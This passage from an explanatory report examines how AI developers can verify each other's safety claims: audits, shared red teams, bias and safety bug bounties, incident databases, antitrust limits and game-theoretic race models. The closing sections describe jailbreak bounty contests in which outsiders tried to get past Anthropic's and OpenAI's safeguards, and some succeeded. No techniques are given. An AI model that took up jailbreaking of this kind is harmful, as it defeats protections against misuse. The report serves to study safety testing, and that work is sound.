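Avin and colleagues add that audits create trust only if people trust the auditors and if developers that fail an audit face consequences. They want auditors to have strong incentives to report accurately, and protection when they raise concerns.

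### A red team that several companies share

Red teaming is a structured attempt to find flaws in a system by acting like someone trying to attack or misuse it. Developers often fail to foresee how their own systems could go wrong, and people who did not build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker. Several large companies already had red teams in 2020, but few developers had staff who knew how to attack AI systems.

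Brundage and colleagues suggest that professionals from different organisations form a community that works on one well-defined kind of AI. Its members could publish good methods, study past cases and warn the whole industry about common weaknesses. Developers would share the cost, so a small company could get help from a better team than it could afford alone. Rivals would also learn about each other. If Alder's engineers helped attack Birch's model, they would see for themselves how thoroughly Birch tests and perhaps what its managers do with the results.

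Developers who do red teaming together might see too much of each other's work, though. The members of a broad group may have little useful to say to each other, while the members of a narrow one are likely to be direct competitors. The report's example is self-driving cars, where companies have much to gain from pooling what they know and strong reasons to protect it. Companies that cannot agree on how to handle secrets could still share general tools and methods, as cybersecurity does with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques maintained by the nonprofit MITRE. Avin and colleagues suggest having an independent third party do the red teaming, which would also reduce the legal risk of competitors working together.

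The report warns in a footnote that shared red teams could become too similar. Suppose Alder's team and Birch's team each find 70 percent of the flaws in any model. If they search independently, together they miss only 9 percent. If they have learned the same methods and find the same flaws, they miss 30 percent, but managers may feel safer because two teams have looked.

### Paying strangers to find flaws

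Software companies have paid outsiders many millions of dollars for reporting security bugs. These rewards give people who find a bug a legal alternative to publishing it or selling it to criminals. Brundage and colleagues propose extending these "bug bounties" to bias and safety problems in AI.

In 2020, outsiders had little incentive to look for such problems and no formal way to report them. They often went to the press or social media, as some customers did when they suspected that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits. Academics made some of the most important discoveries, such as racial bias in a healthcare algorithm that affected millions of patients. With a bounty, a developer might learn of a problem before it reached the press.

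The developer would pay people who find flaws, and would have to set the amounts according to how severe and widespread each flaw is. This is hard when one person finds that a chatbot gives slightly worse medical advice to speakers of one dialect, and another finds a way to make it explain how to poison someone. Many flaws in AI systems also have no ready fix. The report suggests paying people who find some of these anyway, because an accurate warning is useful to those who rely on the system.

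Another difficulty is deciding when to publish reported flaws. Security researchers commonly give a company a deadline to respond before they reveal a bug. AI researchers had no comparable custom, and a deadline is less helpful if the company doesn't know how to fix the flaw. But if a company can keep reports private indefinitely, the programme gives outsiders little assurance. Poorly defined bounties could also attract talented people to work of little value.

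Alder would find a lack of claims the hardest result to interpret. If nobody claims a reward from Birch in three months, the model may have few flaws, the prizes may be too small, or hardly anyone may be looking. Brundage and colleagues worry that the community of bounty hunters could be too small to provide strong assurance. Avin and colleagues add that bounties do not shift the burden of finding flaws away from developers, who should also put more resources into finding them before they release anything.

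### Telling others what went wrong

The report defines an AI incident as a case of undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm. A company that describes an incident publicly risks its reputation, while all its competitors can learn from the mistake without taking that risk. Avin and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and say it is worse when a company cannot trust its competitors to report their own failures. Distrust may therefore discourage companies from reporting incidents, much as it may discourage testing.

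The report proposes that developers describe incidents to a neutral intermediary under a confidentiality agreement. The intermediary would remove details that reveal the source, and it or another organisation would run a secure database that researchers would search for patterns. Some incident reports could be restricted to people with access, and some companies might choose to put their names to theirs. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, had already begun a database by having volunteers and contractors collect publicly known incidents. Brundage and colleagues list what a database of confidential incidents would need, but don't say who would pay for it.

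Anonymity is likely to work best when there are many developers. If only a handful of companies could have built the system, a detailed report may reveal which one filed it, and others may learn little from a vague one. A database also cannot show that a company has reported everything. A developer that reports five incidents may be more honest than one that reports none, or it may just have had more accidents.

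Anonymous reports could show both Alder and Birch that a certain kind of failure is more likely or more harmful than they had thought, though unlike audits, they would not tell Alder whether Birch is careful. In the 2019 paper's terms, this affects Shared Downside, the cost when everyone cuts corners, more than trust. It could make both companies want more testing even if neither learned anything about the other. Avin and colleagues expect that governments might eventually make reporting compulsory, and a company would then have less reason to fear being the only one to report a failure.

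### Software, chips and academic checks

The three software mechanisms would mostly give auditors better material. An audit trail is a log of the steps in building, testing and running a system, much like an aircraft's flight recorder. In 2020, AI had no agreed standard for what to log. Interpretability research tries to explain how and why a model produces its answers. An explanation has to be clear enough for its reader and match what the model does, since a clear but false one would create unwarranted trust in the model. Privacy-preserving machine learning includes several ways to protect the data and models involved in training. In federated learning, people's raw data stays on their own devices, which send out only updates to the model. Encrypted computation lets a model train or run on data without decrypting it, which could allow an auditor to examine a sensitive model more securely.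 These privacy techniques tend to make models slower, less accurate or harder to build, and a developer may need to combine several.

Two of the hardware proposals, secure chips and more exact measurement of compute, would let outsiders check what a developer's machines are doing. The third would give academics more computing power, so that those without a financial interest in a product could test companies' models and try to reproduce their results. They can do some of this over the internet with little compute, but a team with its own copy of a model can find problems that remote testing would miss. Running that copy may take more than one computer, since some language models were already too large for a single machine in 2020. Avin and colleagues kept the institutional and software mechanisms in their 2021 update but left out the three hardware ones.

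### Why rivals cannot simply agree to be careful

Developers that cooperate on safety may break antitrust law. An appendix to the 2020 report explains the problem, mainly for the United States, where the law forbids "unreasonable" restraints on trade and courts judge reasonableness by the effect on consumers. Courts condemn some agreements outright, including those that fix prices, limit output or divide up a market. They judge others case by case under the Rule of Reason, considering the business concerned and the history and effects of the restraint.

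The courts have refused to accept public safety as a defence in antitrust cases. The appendix relies on the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade its members to submit competitive bids for engineering work. When the government sued, the society argued that price competition would lead to inferior engineering and endanger the public. The trial court rejected this justification and struck down the ban without deciding how real the danger was. The Supreme Court also rejected the defence. It reasoned that Congress had chosen to protect competition when it passed the antitrust laws, so a defendant could not justify restraining competition by arguing that competition was harmful.

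Justice Blackmun, in a separate opinion joined by Justice Rehnquist, agreed with the result but objected to the Court's suggestion that the law forbids any professional ethics rule that reduces competition overall. He wanted courts to keep some flexibility for professions with a long tradition of regulating themselves. AI developers have no such tradition, so his argument might not help them much.

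Suppose Alder and Birch agree that neither will release a model without three months of testing. If a customer or the government sued, they could not defend the agreement just by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous, because the engineers' similar argument about buildings and bridges failed. Brundage and colleagues also list slower progress among the harms that cooperation between competitors can cause. The delay that makes the agreement useful for safety could therefore count against it in court.

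Other kinds of cooperation are easier to defend. American authorities accept that competitors can benefit consumers by working together, for instance by creating new products, sharing useful know-how or saving money through scale. A common set of safety tests might qualify. Avin and colleagues suggest that antitrust concerns about industry standards are manageable if governments require the standards, if companies develop voluntary ones in an open process, or if everyone can use them on fair terms. A third-party auditor also avoids several legal problems, because Birch can show the auditor its plans without showing them to Alder.

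Checking is therefore legally safer than the agreement it would support. Alder and Birch could both hire auditors, publish the conclusions and decide separately whether to wait. That could be enough in the milder version of their dilemma, where a head start is worth little. If a head start is worth a lot, they would need a binding promise, and might need a government to make it lawful.

### What checking cannot settle

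Brundage and colleagues call their proposals incremental improvements and give three reasons why verifiable claims cannot ensure responsible behaviour. One is the gap between the narrow claims that are easy to verify and the broad ones that people care about. Later data suggests that safety claims are hard to support. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* analysed 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards, which are short documents that developers publish about their models, and 24 reports from HELM, a project that tests language models. Only 38 percent of all the claims had good support, compared with 26 percent of the safety claims. Another 28 percent of the safety claims had no support. The study measures how well developers back up their claims, so a poorly supported claim may still be true.

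Making a claim even narrower does not always help, because it may no longer mean what people think it means. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gives the example of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to data to protect individuals. In a simple version, each person in a survey flips a coin and answers honestly if it lands heads. If it lands tails, a second flip decides the answer. When 40 percent of people say yes, the researchers can work out that the true share is about 30 percent, but they cannot tell whether any particular yes was honest. A developer can state exactly how much protection the noise gives. The guarantee limits what others can learn about whether a person's record is in the data, but many people would take it to mean that nobody can learn anything about them.

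*Don't Trust the Process* turns this kind of worry into a general criticism of technical verification. It agrees that a competitive race can tempt developers to exaggerate how well their systems work or how responsible they are. But it argues that the cryptographic and statistical methods for checking developers depend on shared, unexamined assumptions, which researchers make when they turn a messy governance problem into one a computer can handle. The objection is weaker against an audit in which people can ask new questions as they go, though auditors also have to decide what to measure. Brundage and colleagues had already accepted part of the point when they warned that non-experts may have a different idea of privacy from the one a developer can prove.

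Their second reason is that people may not bother to verify a claim even if they can. Consumers who care about privacy still choose products because of convenience or brand loyalty, and the report says the burden of checking should not fall on them. A rival like Alder would be more motivated to find out whether Birch cuts corners, and it has engineers who could understand the evidence, but Birch has more reason to keep that evidence from Alder than from any customer.

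The third reason is that a developer may carry on as before after someone proves its claim false. Communities that AI harms often lack the political power to stop it, and Brundage and colleagues conclude that governments will have to require evidence for important claims and restrict some uses of AI. They admit that their own workshop had too few people from such communities. Fewer than a third of the participants were women, and people of colour, people with disabilities and people on low incomes were under-represented. Alder has more power than most victims, but if it catches Birch skipping tests, its easiest response is to skip its own tests.

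The report's appendix on arms control considers the same problem between countries. It identifies four conditions that make agreements more likely to succeed: the line between permitted and forbidden weapons is clear, the weapon seems more horrible than useful, countries can check on each other, and only a few countries need to take part. Countries have sometimes held back without a formal agreement, as with neutron bombs. At other times, agreements have failed even though governments sincerely wanted restraint. Around the turn of the twentieth century, they agreed on rules to limit submarines, poison gas and weapons dropped from the air, but cooperation broke down in wartime.

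## What race models say about checking and cheap safety, 2019 to 2026

Brundage and colleagues did not test the argument that a lack of verifiable claims can worsen a race. Economists, political scientists and computer scientists have built mathematical models that help separate what developers know about each other from what they give up to be safe. In these models, letting developers check each other can fail, and so can reducing what they give up for safety. Better information about a rival sometimes makes a race more dangerous. Three small games, with payoffs invented for illustration, show where each remedy works.

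### Two games and an audit

The table gives Alder's payoffs in two of the games. Birch's are the same with the roles swapped. "Assurance game" is another name for the Stag Hunt.

| Game | What Alder does | Birch takes care | Birch cuts corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Takes care | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cuts corners | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game | Takes care | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game | Cuts corners | 3 | 2 |

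A race can be a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example when a head start is worth a lot. Alder then gains one point by cutting corners, whatever Birch does. In a single round, a perfect report on Birch would not change Alder's choice, but raising its payoff for safety by more than one point would.

A report becomes useful in this game once a penalty depends on it. Suppose both companies sign a contract that fines a company 5 points if an inspector catches it cutting corners. If inspectors catch more than one breach in five, the expected penalty exceeds the one-point gain from cutting corners, and both companies take care.

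In the assurance game, *p* is again the probability that Birch takes care. Alder's expected payoff is 4*p* from taking care and 2 + *p* from cutting corners, so taking care is at least as good for Alder when *p* is at least 2/3. If safety becomes easier and adds *x* points to Alder's payoff from taking care, this threshold falls to (2 − *x*)/3. At *x* = 2 the threshold is zero, so Alder no longer needs to trust Birch to take care.

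Now suppose Alder puts *p* at 0.4 and then learns that Birch has passed an audit. The auditor passes 90 percent of careful companies and 20 percent of those that cut corners. Of 100 companies like Birch, 40 are careful and 36 of them pass, while 60 cut corners and 12 of them pass. So 36 of the 48 companies that pass are careful, and the audit raises *p* to 0.75, which is enough for Alder to be careful too. If the auditor instead passes 60 percent of the companies that cut corners, 36 of those pass too, so *p* rises only to 0.5 and Alder would still cut corners. But if safety also meant giving up half a point less, Alder would need a *p* of only 0.5, and the lenient audit would be just enough.

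An audit can also destroy justified trust. If *p* starts at 0.7, Alder takes care without any audit. The stricter auditor wrongly fails 7 of every 70 careful companies, and because a failed audit lowers *p* to about 0.23, Alder would cut corners in response to each of those 7 failures. But the auditor also catches 24 of every 30 companies that do cut corners, so Alder may still want the audit.

Birch also has to trust Alder. If Birch thinks Alder will cut corners, Birch will cut them too, even if its own last audit went well. So each company needs good evidence about the other, and needs to know that the other has received good evidence about it.

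### What a false alarm costs

The third game is repeated. Both companies take care until a public alarm, such as a leaked memo or a bad audit, and then both cut corners permanently. In any round, the alarm goes off with probability *q* if someone has cut corners and with a lower probability *f* if nobody has. A company that cuts corners gains *g* in that round. After an alarm, each company earns *L* less per round than before. Each values the next round at δ times the current one, where δ is a little below 1.

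To find out when cooperation holds, count a round after the collapse as worth nothing, so that a round of cooperation is worth *L*. Let *S* be the value of intact cooperation at the start of a round. A careful company gets *L* now and, with probability 1 − *f*, still has *S* in the next round:

*S* = *L* + δ(1 − *f*)*S*, so *S* = *L*/(1 − δ(1 − *f*)).

If it cuts corners once, it gains *g*, but the chance of an alarm rises from *f* to *q*. That costs it δ(*q* − *f*)*S* on average. Cooperation therefore holds if

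*g* ≤ δ(*q* − *f*)*L*/(1 − δ(1 − *f*)).

With δ at 0.9, *L* at 1 and *q* at 0.5, cooperation can survive a temptation of up to 4.5 if there are no false alarms, but only about 1.9 if *f* is 0.1. Halving the alarm's chance of catching a cheat, with no false alarms, would lower the limit to 2.25. In this example, then, one false alarm in ten careful rounds does more harm than missing half of the breaches the alarm used to catch. False alarms weaken the deterrent in two ways. A careful company has less to lose by cheating if it may be blamed anyway, and cooperation is worth less to it if a false alarm will probably end that cooperation within about ten rounds.

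The companies could resume cooperation ten rounds after an alarm. Cooperation would then be worth more, since an accident would no longer end it for good, but the milder threat would lower the limit from about 1.9 to about 1.5.

Cheaper safety can make up for an unreliable alarm. Suppose the temptation is 2.5 and one careful round in ten sets off the alarm, so cooperation fails. If safety becomes cheaper by *x*, companies that take care do better by *x*, so the gain from cutting corners falls by *x* and the loss from a collapse rises by *x*. A saving of about 0.21 is enough to restore cooperation.

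### Short races and long ones

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model how the length of a race changes the value of monitoring. Teams work through a series of steps towards a large prize. A careful team pays a small cost at each step. A careless team avoids that cost and moves *v* times as fast, but with probability *r* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. The teams also share some market income in every round, but a careless team earns nothing in a round if outsiders catch it.

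The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies of others who are doing well rather than calculate the best one. Some of the 100 simulated players always take care, some never do, and others start carefully and then do whatever their rival did last.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. Two players share the prize if both are careful or both are careless. Two careless players reach it *v* times sooner than two careful ones, but keep it only with probability 1 − *r*. Both players therefore do better when both are careful if *v*(1 − *r*) is less than 1, that is, if *r* is above 1 − 1/*v*.

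Careful behaviour spreads, however, only if it does better than carelessness against an even mix of careful and careless rivals. A careful player gets half the prize from a careful rival and nothing from a careless one. A careless player gets the whole prize from a careful rival and half from a careless one, which is three times as much on average, and gets it faster. Careful behaviour therefore spreads only if *r* is above 1 − 1/(3*v*). If carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off taking care once the risk of a setback is above 33 percent, but careful behaviour spreads only above 78 percent. The gap between the two figures widens with more competitors, because a single careless team can take the prize from all the others.

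Players who copy their rival's last move see exactly what that rival did, but in a short race they do not change either threshold, because the careless team is already ahead by the time they respond. Catching the careless team also helps little, because the team loses only one round's income, which is tiny next to the prize.

In a long race, by contrast, the income from each round outweighs the distant prize. With the paper's figures (a market worth 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and a careless team 1.5 times as fast), if nobody ever catches careless players, those who always take care win out over them only when *r* is above about 64 percent. If outsiders catch careless players half the time, careful behaviour spreads even when carelessness carries no risk of a setback. When outside monitoring is weak, players who copy their rival's last move survive at lower levels of risk than those who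 always take care. So being able to see a rival's conduct can sustain safety in a long race, as it can in the repeated game.

In Han and colleagues' model, less monitoring can raise what the paper calls social welfare, meaning the average benefit to the competitors. This happens in a long race with a low risk of setbacks, where the players would earn more on average if they took more risks. In an extension the teams share the damage from a disaster, but the measure still excludes people outside the race, whom a regulator would be trying to protect.

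### Promises that carry a penalty

In earlier work by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, players could punish any careless rival by slowing it down. This discouraged carelessness even where the risk was low enough for everyone to benefit from speed. Their 2021 paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, proposes punishing only players who break a promise. Before a race, two players can agree to take care. If either refuses, both may do as they like.

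When the risk is low, players who move fast and refuse to promise to take care come to dominate. At intermediate risk, many players promise to take care, keep the promise if the other player also makes it, punish a partner who breaks it, and act carelessly if there is no agreement. As a result, players are careful more often than they would be with punishment alone. The results are much the same if an institution outside the race does the punishing.

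Punishing a rival also slows the punisher. If it slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat, some players make promises and break them. Han and colleagues suggest that damaging a cheat's public reputation might slow the punisher less.

This result gives some support to agreements between developers, but the model assumes that players always know whether their partner kept the promise in the previous round. Verification that missed half the breaches would weaken the threat of punishment, and verification that wrongly accused honest players would make promising less attractive. The model also assumes that every player can slow down a cheat, but Alder can't do that to Birch unless a contract or a government gives it the power.

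### When safer technology leads to more risk

In the invented games, cheaper safety always helps because companies either take care or don't. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives competitors more options. Two countries race to be first to use a powerful technology and learn more about it over time. At each stage, a country can wait, use a version it understands well, or use a more capable version it understands less well. The more capable version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that hurts both countries.

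Making a powerful system safer reduces the risk each time someone uses it, but it can also lead a country to use it in the first place, an effect called risk compensation. Suppose Alder can release a modest system worth 10 with a 2 percent risk of disaster, or a powerful one worth 11 with a 20 percent risk, and that a disaster leaves it with nothing. The modest system has an expected value of 9.8 and the powerful one 8.8, so Alder releases the modest one. If researchers then reduce the powerful system's risk to 8 percent, its expected value rises to about 10.1 and Alder releases it instead. The safety research has therefore raised the risk to everyone from 2 to 8 percent. It leaves everyone safer than before only if it reduces the powerful system's risk below 2 percent.

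But if Alder feared Birch enough to value the powerful system at 13, it would release the system even with a 20 percent risk, so reducing that risk to 8 percent would make a disaster less likely. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce total risk when enmity is high. When enmity is lower, an improvement has to be larger to do more good than harm. Bitter rivals are still more dangerous, because higher enmity never makes a disaster less likely in this model.

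This kind of safety research differs somewhat from a quicker test. A quicker test that Alder would otherwise have skipped can reveal a dangerous flaw and stop a release. But a technique that makes very capable systems a little safer may speed up their release, in which case the reduction in risk per system overstates the benefit.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) shows another limit to that remedy. It models two firms that adjust their speed while safety research advances steadily. Faster safety research makes it easier for the firms to hold back, but Fudenberg and Koh find that endless racing remains an equilibrium at some levels of risk even if safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. The danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of the safety research, so if the two firms are level and Birch races anyway, pausing would lose Alder profit without reducing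 the danger. At intermediate levels of risk, holding back together and racing are both equilibria, so the firms could end up in either.

### When knowing more about a rival makes things worse

Knowing how strong a rival is can be more dangerous than not knowing, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In their model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two countries give up some speed for safety, as in the older model, but the one with the lower score can still win. If the countries' scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

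*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive the race is. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows, the higher score becomes certain to win.

The table applies the paper's formula to two countries that know nothing about either side's capability. Enmity and the spread of capability are both 1, values that gave a 50 percent risk in the older model.

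| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a half-point lead | Safety level each country chooses | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 92% | 0.69 | 31% |
| 10 | 99% | 0.58 | 42% |
| No luck at all | 100% | 0.5 | 50% |

Luck makes the race safer because a small gain in speed then gives little advantage. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races, in which luck matters less, are usually more dangerous. They expect decisive races when a new technology is mainly an improved version of an existing one, since everyone knows how to turn resources into progress.

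Information about capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. If two countries learn that they are far apart, they compete less. Albert Einstein, for example, later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But if the countries learn that they are close, both cut safety drastically to get ahead. Overall, if the race is highly decisive, making capabilities public is more dangerous than letting each country know only its own, and otherwise it is safer.

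An audit that reports only whether Birch finished its tests would avoid this problem, because the race model concerns capability, not conduct. In practice the two are hard to separate. For example, testing whether an AI system can plan a cyberattack also reveals how capable the system is. If Alder learned from the result that Birch was only a few weeks behind, it might skip a test it had meant to run.

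### How quickly a rival finds out

Information about conduct can also backfire, depending on how quickly it arrives. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at full speed until they decide to stop for good. A disaster can happen only while at least one is still advancing. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past a certain point, because a firm that reaches it knows that its rival will see it stop and then want to stop too. If firms learn this only after a delay, a firm that stops falls behind while its rival keeps racing, and the risk of disaster continues until the rival notices. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

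News of a stop has to arrive faster if a firm gains more from advancing or cares less about the future. In one of the paper's examples, a disaster comes after one unit of time on average if the firms keep racing, and endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if news of a stop takes more than 15 units on average. Even very slow checking is enough in this example because stopping together is worth over eight times as much as racing forever.

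The result changes when a firm also fears that its rival may be reckless and will never stop. The firms can then cooperate by stopping on an agreed date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Faster news of whether a rival has stopped makes stopping first more attractive, because a sensible rival will follow sooner. But it also makes it less risky to ignore the agreed date and keep racing until the rival has stopped, and if both firms do that, neither stops.

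With the same figures as before, suppose each firm sees about an 8 percent chance that its rival is sensible. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, the firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than 0.6, a firm is willing to stop first. Partial transparency is therefore worst at this level of trust. If the chance that the rival is sensible is below about 5 percent, no speed of checking prevents the race.

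These probabilities are low because the example assumes that disaster is very likely and that stopping together is very valuable. They are not estimates for real companies. AI developers could still be tempted to wait for confirmation before stopping. If Alder and Birch agree to begin a pause on Monday, and an inspector will confirm on Friday that both have stopped, each may prefer to keep working until Friday. If the inspector reported within an hour, they would gain little by waiting, and either could stop first with little risk of falling behind.

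### Inspection that exposes secrets

Even when checking would make restraint possible, the parties may refuse it because of what inspectors would see. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals rarely negotiate the same balance of power with fewer weapons, which would save them money. They argue that the main obstacle is that an agreement has to make a country's arming visible enough to prove compliance, but not so visible that it threatens the country's security. An inspector who counts missiles in their silos also learns where the silos are. The main results hold when Coe and Vaynman extend their model, in an appendix, to let both sides arm.

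Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Birch would gain 3 points by breaking its agreement with Alder and lose 10 if an inspector caught it. The inspector then has to catch at least 30 percent of breaches to deter it. But more thorough inspection also leaks more of Birch's methods. If Birch loses 1 point in leaked secrets for every 10 percentage points of detection, and the agreement is worth 4 points to it, Birch will accept detection of up to 40 percent, so an agreement is possible anywhere between 30 and 40 percent. If the same inspections leak twice as much, Birch will accept no more than 20 percent, and no level of inspection is both acceptable to Birch and enough to deter it.

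Both companies would then race for lack of verification, even though an inspector could do the checks and both would gain from a verified agreement. Birch needs either checks that reveal less for each breach they catch, such as an audit that reports only a conclusion, or a smaller loss if a secret gets out. More inspection would not solve the problem, but less burdensome safety measures would help. If they lowered Birch's gain from cheating from 3 points to 1.5, the inspector would need to catch only 15 percent of breaches, and the agreement would be possible even with the inspections that leak more.

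Countries have accepted very different amounts of inspection, from almost none to officials inside each other's bases. The New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) attributes part of the difference to domestic politics. Uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries. This suggests that what Birch would accept from an inspector may change with its management as well as the technology.

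*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models another kind of bargain, in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can hold without an outside authority to enforce it. But when the rewards for leading are high, it prevents a race only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries. The leader also has to share knowledge, which a company like Alder may want to avoid.

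### Which game are they playing?

Nobody can tell from the models alone which game real developers are in. If Alder and Birch both cut corners, they could be in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each would do so whatever it knew about the other, or in the assurance game, where each does so for fear that the other will. Executives' statements do not show which game it is either. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both indicated that they would favour slowing down if all their competitors did. Players in either game would say this, because they prefer mutual care to mutual carelessness, but in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma they would still race.

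An observer would need to know what a company would do if it were sure its rivals were being careful to tell the games apart. That depends on the company's payoffs, such as the value of reaching customers three months early. The payoffs in the models are assumptions, and some of the conclusions follow closely from them. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which considers whether self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), gives each country only two options: pause completely, with no risk, or race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A government that put the risk at 1 percent would have much less reason to pause, and the model leaves out the option of merely slowing down.

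*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the usual case for racing towards superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. The AI would also have to improve extremely fast, which is when people are most likely to lose control of it. The paper concludes that rational, well-informed countries would prefer mutual restraint and lack only trust. This conclusion depends heavily on the countries being well informed. A government that did not believe in these dangers would still want to race, and a report showing that its rival was holding back would not change its mind unless it first had better evidence about the technology.

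The models also differ on what happens when developers stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends as soon as no developer is advancing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a system that has outpaced safety research stays dangerous during a pause until the research catches up. If the second model is more accurate, inspectors would have to check how companies use their existing AI models as well as whether they have stopped training new ones. In both models, a company is a single player with one set of aims, although a chief executive, a safety team and an investor may want different things, and an employee may leak information that auditors don't have access to.

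Experiments can show whether people behave as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of players chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of ending it. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and gave them a larger immediate payoff, but raised their own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race.

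The researchers found no significant difference between groups facing a maximum risk of 60 percent and 90 percent, though they had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful. A separate measure of people's willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. In later, unplanned analyses of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were roughly 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one, other things being equal. People who began with unsafe choices also tended to continue making them.

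This resembles how some players in Han's models copy their rival's last move, and it means that seeing a rival's choices can make players more careless as well as more careful. But the experiment varied only the maximum risk. To compare the two remedies, researchers would have to hide the rival's choices from some pairs and make safe development cheaper for others.

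## Audits, red teams and bounties in practice, 2021 to 2024

In race models, each player usually has an accurate view of its rival, or a report whose error rate it knows. Nobody had such a report on an AI developer in 2021. Over the next few years, companies, hackers and governments tried several of the institutional proposals from 2020, mostly voluntarily. To learn anything about Birch from the results, Alder would need to know who had examined Birch's model, how much of it they could see, and whether they were free to report what they found.

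### Bounties, from photo cropping to jailbreaks

Twitter held what it billed as the industry's first bias bounty in 2021, for the program that cropped photos on the site by predicting which part of a picture mattered most. Users had complained in October 2020 that the program did not treat everyone equally, and Twitter's own tests had confirmed this. Tech Brew (2021) reported that the contest, which had $7,000 in prizes, opened on July 30 and that Twitter announced the winners little more than a week later.

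The winning entry showed that the program favoured slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine faces. Other entrants found that it rarely picked out people with white hair in group photos and favoured English over Arabic script in memes. Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* describes the scoring system as the hardest part, because it had to be concrete enough to compare entries but broad enough to cover very different harms.

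A rival could have relied on these findings. According to HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases*, Twitter gave the entrants the model and its code, so they could repeat each other's tests. But Twitter was already phasing out the model. AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* objected that the company had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anyone could already test by posting pictures from a dummy account. Twitter did not open the algorithms that order the timeline and match users to advertisements.

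AI developers later offered bounties for universal jailbreaks, a more dangerous kind of flaw. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for a range of forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a two-month contest to find one. The 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a guarded version of Claude answer ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None of them got answers to all ten with one jailbreak.

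This is weaker evidence than it looks. If people found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 1,000 hours of effort, a 3,000-hour search would still find none about 5 percent of the time. So at 95 percent confidence, the contest rules out only rates above one per 1,000 hours, and a determined group of criminals could put in far more than 1,000 hours.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack an improved version for a week, and 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. The two contests are hard to compare, because the earlier system was a prototype that refused too many harmless questions to be practical. Anthropic also pointed out that contestants got immediate feedback from an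 automatic grader on whether an answer was detailed enough, which no criminal would have, and that it did not repair the safeguards during the week, although it would in real use.

Alder could learn something from a public contest with named winners, since Anthropic could hardly have hidden the result. Later programmes are more secretive. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, but participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need Anthropic's consent to publish any jailbreak, even one it has fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of its safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biological bounty a permanent private programme, raised the reward to $50,000 and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026).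 Its public safety bounty, launched in March 2026, covers problems such as an attacker hijacking a user's AI agent, but excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026).

The secrecy is reasonable because a published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon. But it means Alder can see the size of Birch's reward without knowing whether anyone has claimed it. A large reward might be a sign of confidence in the safeguards, but a big company that had been careless could easily afford to offer $50,000 too.

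### Red teams, private and public

OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to get harmful answers from GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. They reported to OpenAI, which decided what to publish. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviews six red-team exercises, including those on GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, and notes that industry teams do not disclose all their methods. A rival reading about such an exercise could see that a company had looked for flaws but could not easily judge how thoroughly.

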